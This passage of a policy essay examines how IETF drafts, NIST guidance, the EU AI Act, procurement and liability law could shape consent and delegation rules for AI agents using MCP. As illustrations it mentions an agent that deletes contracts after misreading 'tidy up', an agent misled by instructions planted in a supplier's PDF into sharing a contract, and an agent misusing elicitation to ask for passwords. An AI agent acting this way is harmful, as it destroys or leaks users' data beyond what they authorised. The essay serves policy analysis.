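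At the OAuth group's meeting on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts about agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). He had used Claude to find them but couldn't read them all. Seven of them proposed ways to delegate authority, and it was unclear how they overlapped. Two days later, a presentation to the WIMSE group described the existing OAuth documents on delegation as a "maze" (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-wimse-01*, 2026).

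Later drafts address the problem in the Lisbon trip, where the airline's booking agent can't check the user's limit. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that current methods suit one organisation and a few handovers, but don't adequately limit authority that agents keep passing on. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* combining several OAuth extensions so that evidence of the user's consent stays with the request. Both are individual submissions, which anyone can make, so they don't show that the IETF agrees.

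There is also a basic disagreement about whether to extend OAuth or replace it. Kasselman and colleagues want to reuse existing standards. Dick Hardt, the first-named author of OAuth 2.1, told the June meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents' needs, and promoted an alternative with three deployments. Some of MCP's leaders seem closer to Hardt. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* reports that participants in a discussion, including Soria Parra and OpenAI's Nick Cooper, shared the view that OAuth 2.1 is "human-centric" and that agents need something new. People get broad access after slow checks, while agents need narrow access that someone can grant quickly and cancel easily.

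The same few people work on several of these projects, which should help good ideas spread. Aaron Parecki, for example, co-wrote OAuth 2.1, the metadata draft and the draft on agents, and proposed MCP's extension for employers. But at the June meeting, Fletcher worried that a wider charter would achieve little with "the same three people doing all the work". Pieter Kasselman expected some fixes to come soon and deeper changes to take nearly a decade.

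### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published more about agents' permissions than about MCP itself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper dated 5 February, proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked respondents what support they were seeing for MCP. Comments closed on 2 April, and the paper drew more than 600 responses.

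MCP is also among the standards that the project may use, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, which doesn't list A2A. The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, at least for now, so it is more useful to an employer that controls its own agents than to an airline receiving a request from an agent it has never dealt with.

NIST announced a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, community-developed open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the planned guidelines as voluntary, so its claim that the announcement turned agent risk into "a regulatory compliance obligation" is too strong. NIST can influence a company's choices, but the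 initiative doesn't let it order Anthropic or OpenAI to change a default.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that relying too heavily on human approval risks consent fatigue. It compared this to attacks in which criminals send repeated login notifications until the victim accepts one. NIST also noted that an agent could misuse elicitation to ask for passwords, which MCP's rules on ordinary forms prohibit. Consent fatigue is also a risk with the phone notifications in the IETF draft, because users may approve a prompt without reading it even if the phone makes it easier to verify.

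NIST followed this with ten design principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity and only minimal, temporary access, and people should take part when the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. The project's final product will be a practice guide with example systems that NIST has built in its laboratory. That could help smaller companies more than another list of principles, because they could copy a working design.

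Separate guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA shows how hard it is to define an unauthorised action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' practices of 16 October cover "significant uninstructed actions" that break an operator's explicit or implicit controls. If a planted instruction in a supplier's PDF leads the tidying agent to share a contract, the action counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. If the agent deletes contracts because it misunderstood "tidy up", the practices might cover the action, but only if the firm had some control or policy against it. That is difficult to show if the agent had a files:write token with no further limits. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

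### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. An agent that tidies a shared drive normally falls outside this group. The requirement probably applies if a firm gives the agent a folder of job applications and lets it reject candidates.

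Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A firm that turns a general-purpose assistant into a hiring system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. MCP's maintainers have no such duty, because a protocol isn't an AI system.

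The Act requires a person to confirm a system's output in advance only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For a hiring agent, a good review process and a way to stop the agent might be enough. This is close to MCP's recommendation that a person be able to deny tool calls, but a large company that ignores the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

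In 2026 lawmakers postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. By then MCP's maintainers will probably have published at least two more revisions.

Companies can show compliance with the Act by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Agent permissions are not among them, and no harmonised standard seems to specify scopes or the approval of tool calls. The oversight standard could still affect clients, for instance by specifying what a stop control must do.

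Servers are harder to regulate under the Act. A company that supplies tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the necessary information and technical help, but the Act exempts most tools released under a free and open-source licence, as many MCP servers are. The firm could therefore be responsible for overseeing its hiring agent while the developer of a server it depends on has no obligation to help.

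### Contracts, courts and liability

A government can also set conditions as a buyer. An agency could refuse to buy any assistant that permanently deletes files without approval, and could take the wording of that requirement from NIST's principles. Such a contract could directly set the client's defaults, and the vendor might then offer the same defaults to all its customers. There doesn't seem to be a procurement rule of this kind for MCP clients, or an enforcement case decided on the basis of an MCP scope or a missing approval.

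Courts have started to consider whose permission an agent needs. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop through a user's Amazon account. The user had given the agent access, but Amazon argued that the agent also needed Amazon's permission and had to identify itself. A service that runs its own MCP server largely avoids this dispute, because it has chosen to let agents in and its authorization server can refuse a client.

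Liability for damage may have more effect on defaults. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for destroyed data only if she doesn't use it for professional purposes. She might have a claim if a defective agent deleted her family photographs, but the small firm that lost a contract would need another legal basis. She would have to show that the agent was defective, and could cite the lack of a confirmation step as part of her evidence.

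The means available to each body differ mostly in what they can reach:

| Means | MCP's text | Client defaults | Server operators | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF and OpenID standards | If MCP's maintainers adopt them | Only sign-in and tokens, unless approval moves to the authorization server | Yes, through token checks | Little direct effect |
| NIST guidance | By persuasion | By persuasion | By persuasion | Little direct effect |
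| EU AI Act | No | Only in high-risk systems | Mostly through the high-risk system's provider | Fines, but no compensation |
| Government contracts | No | Yes, in products that the government buys | Yes, if the contract covers them | Whatever the contract says |
| Court rulings and liability law | No | By making a careless default expensive | In the same way | Yes |

No outside body in the table can write a consent rule into MCP on its own. But applying the same rule to products would protect users without a change to MCP's text, since the specification already permits clients to ask before every deletion.

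### Whether to wait for working systems

Many engineers prefer to standardise what already works. The chair of the OAuth group told the June meeting that he wants to see "interest & intent to deploy" before the group spends time on a proposal. MCP's history supports this caution. The project deprecated dynamic registration 16 months after recommending it, and removing it would have taken much longer if a law had required every server to offer it. A law that required elicitation in its original form would have caused trouble for companies such as Supabase, whose servers couldn't easily use it.

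Early rules can also favour large companies. Technology Policy Institute (2026) points out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. Google can assign a team to a new authorisation standard, while a company with three developers may have to drop its MCP server.

Standards bodies and governments have reason to act early, because habits become harder to change as more people build on them. Old protocol versions stay in use for years, and developers of unattended agents are designing products on the assumption that the agents won't consult anyone. Working systems are also evidence mainly of what suits the people who build them. A test of whether two programs can exchange messages won't detect that one person's agent has deleted a colleague's contract.

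The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, adds that people and companies would adopt agents more readily if developers first settled the deeper security questions. MCP's growth is evidence that these questions haven't held back adoption. But download counts don't show which jobs people trust agents with, and participants in the foundation's discussion described identity as the main remaining obstacle even for some companies that already run agents at scale. Companies may be adopting agents quickly for low-risk work and holding back on the rest, which would explain both the growth and the remaining concerns.

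The argument for waiting is much stronger for laws that require particular methods than for laws that require results. Nobody knows yet whether phone notifications, questions from servers or signed limits will work best, so a law that required one of them would probably become outdated. A law could instead require that, before an agent permanently deletes someone's files or shares them with an outsider, the service has evidence that the user approved the action or a limit that covers it. Developers could meet that requirement in several ways and change their method later.

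The US model law on electronic transactions provides a precedent. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system can sometimes cancel the transaction if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. This gives online shops a good reason to have a confirmation page, though the law doesn't require one. The rule was written for people who click the wrong button themselves, so it probably doesn't help a user whose own agent makes the mistake.

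A rule for agents would still need exceptions. Asking a company to approve each deletion of a temporary file would produce the fatigue that NIST describes, and a user running an overnight job needs to be able to set limits before she leaves. The largest drive services could meet the rule first, because they already run their own authorization servers and can contact users directly. A small company that relies on someone else's sign-in software would need more time.
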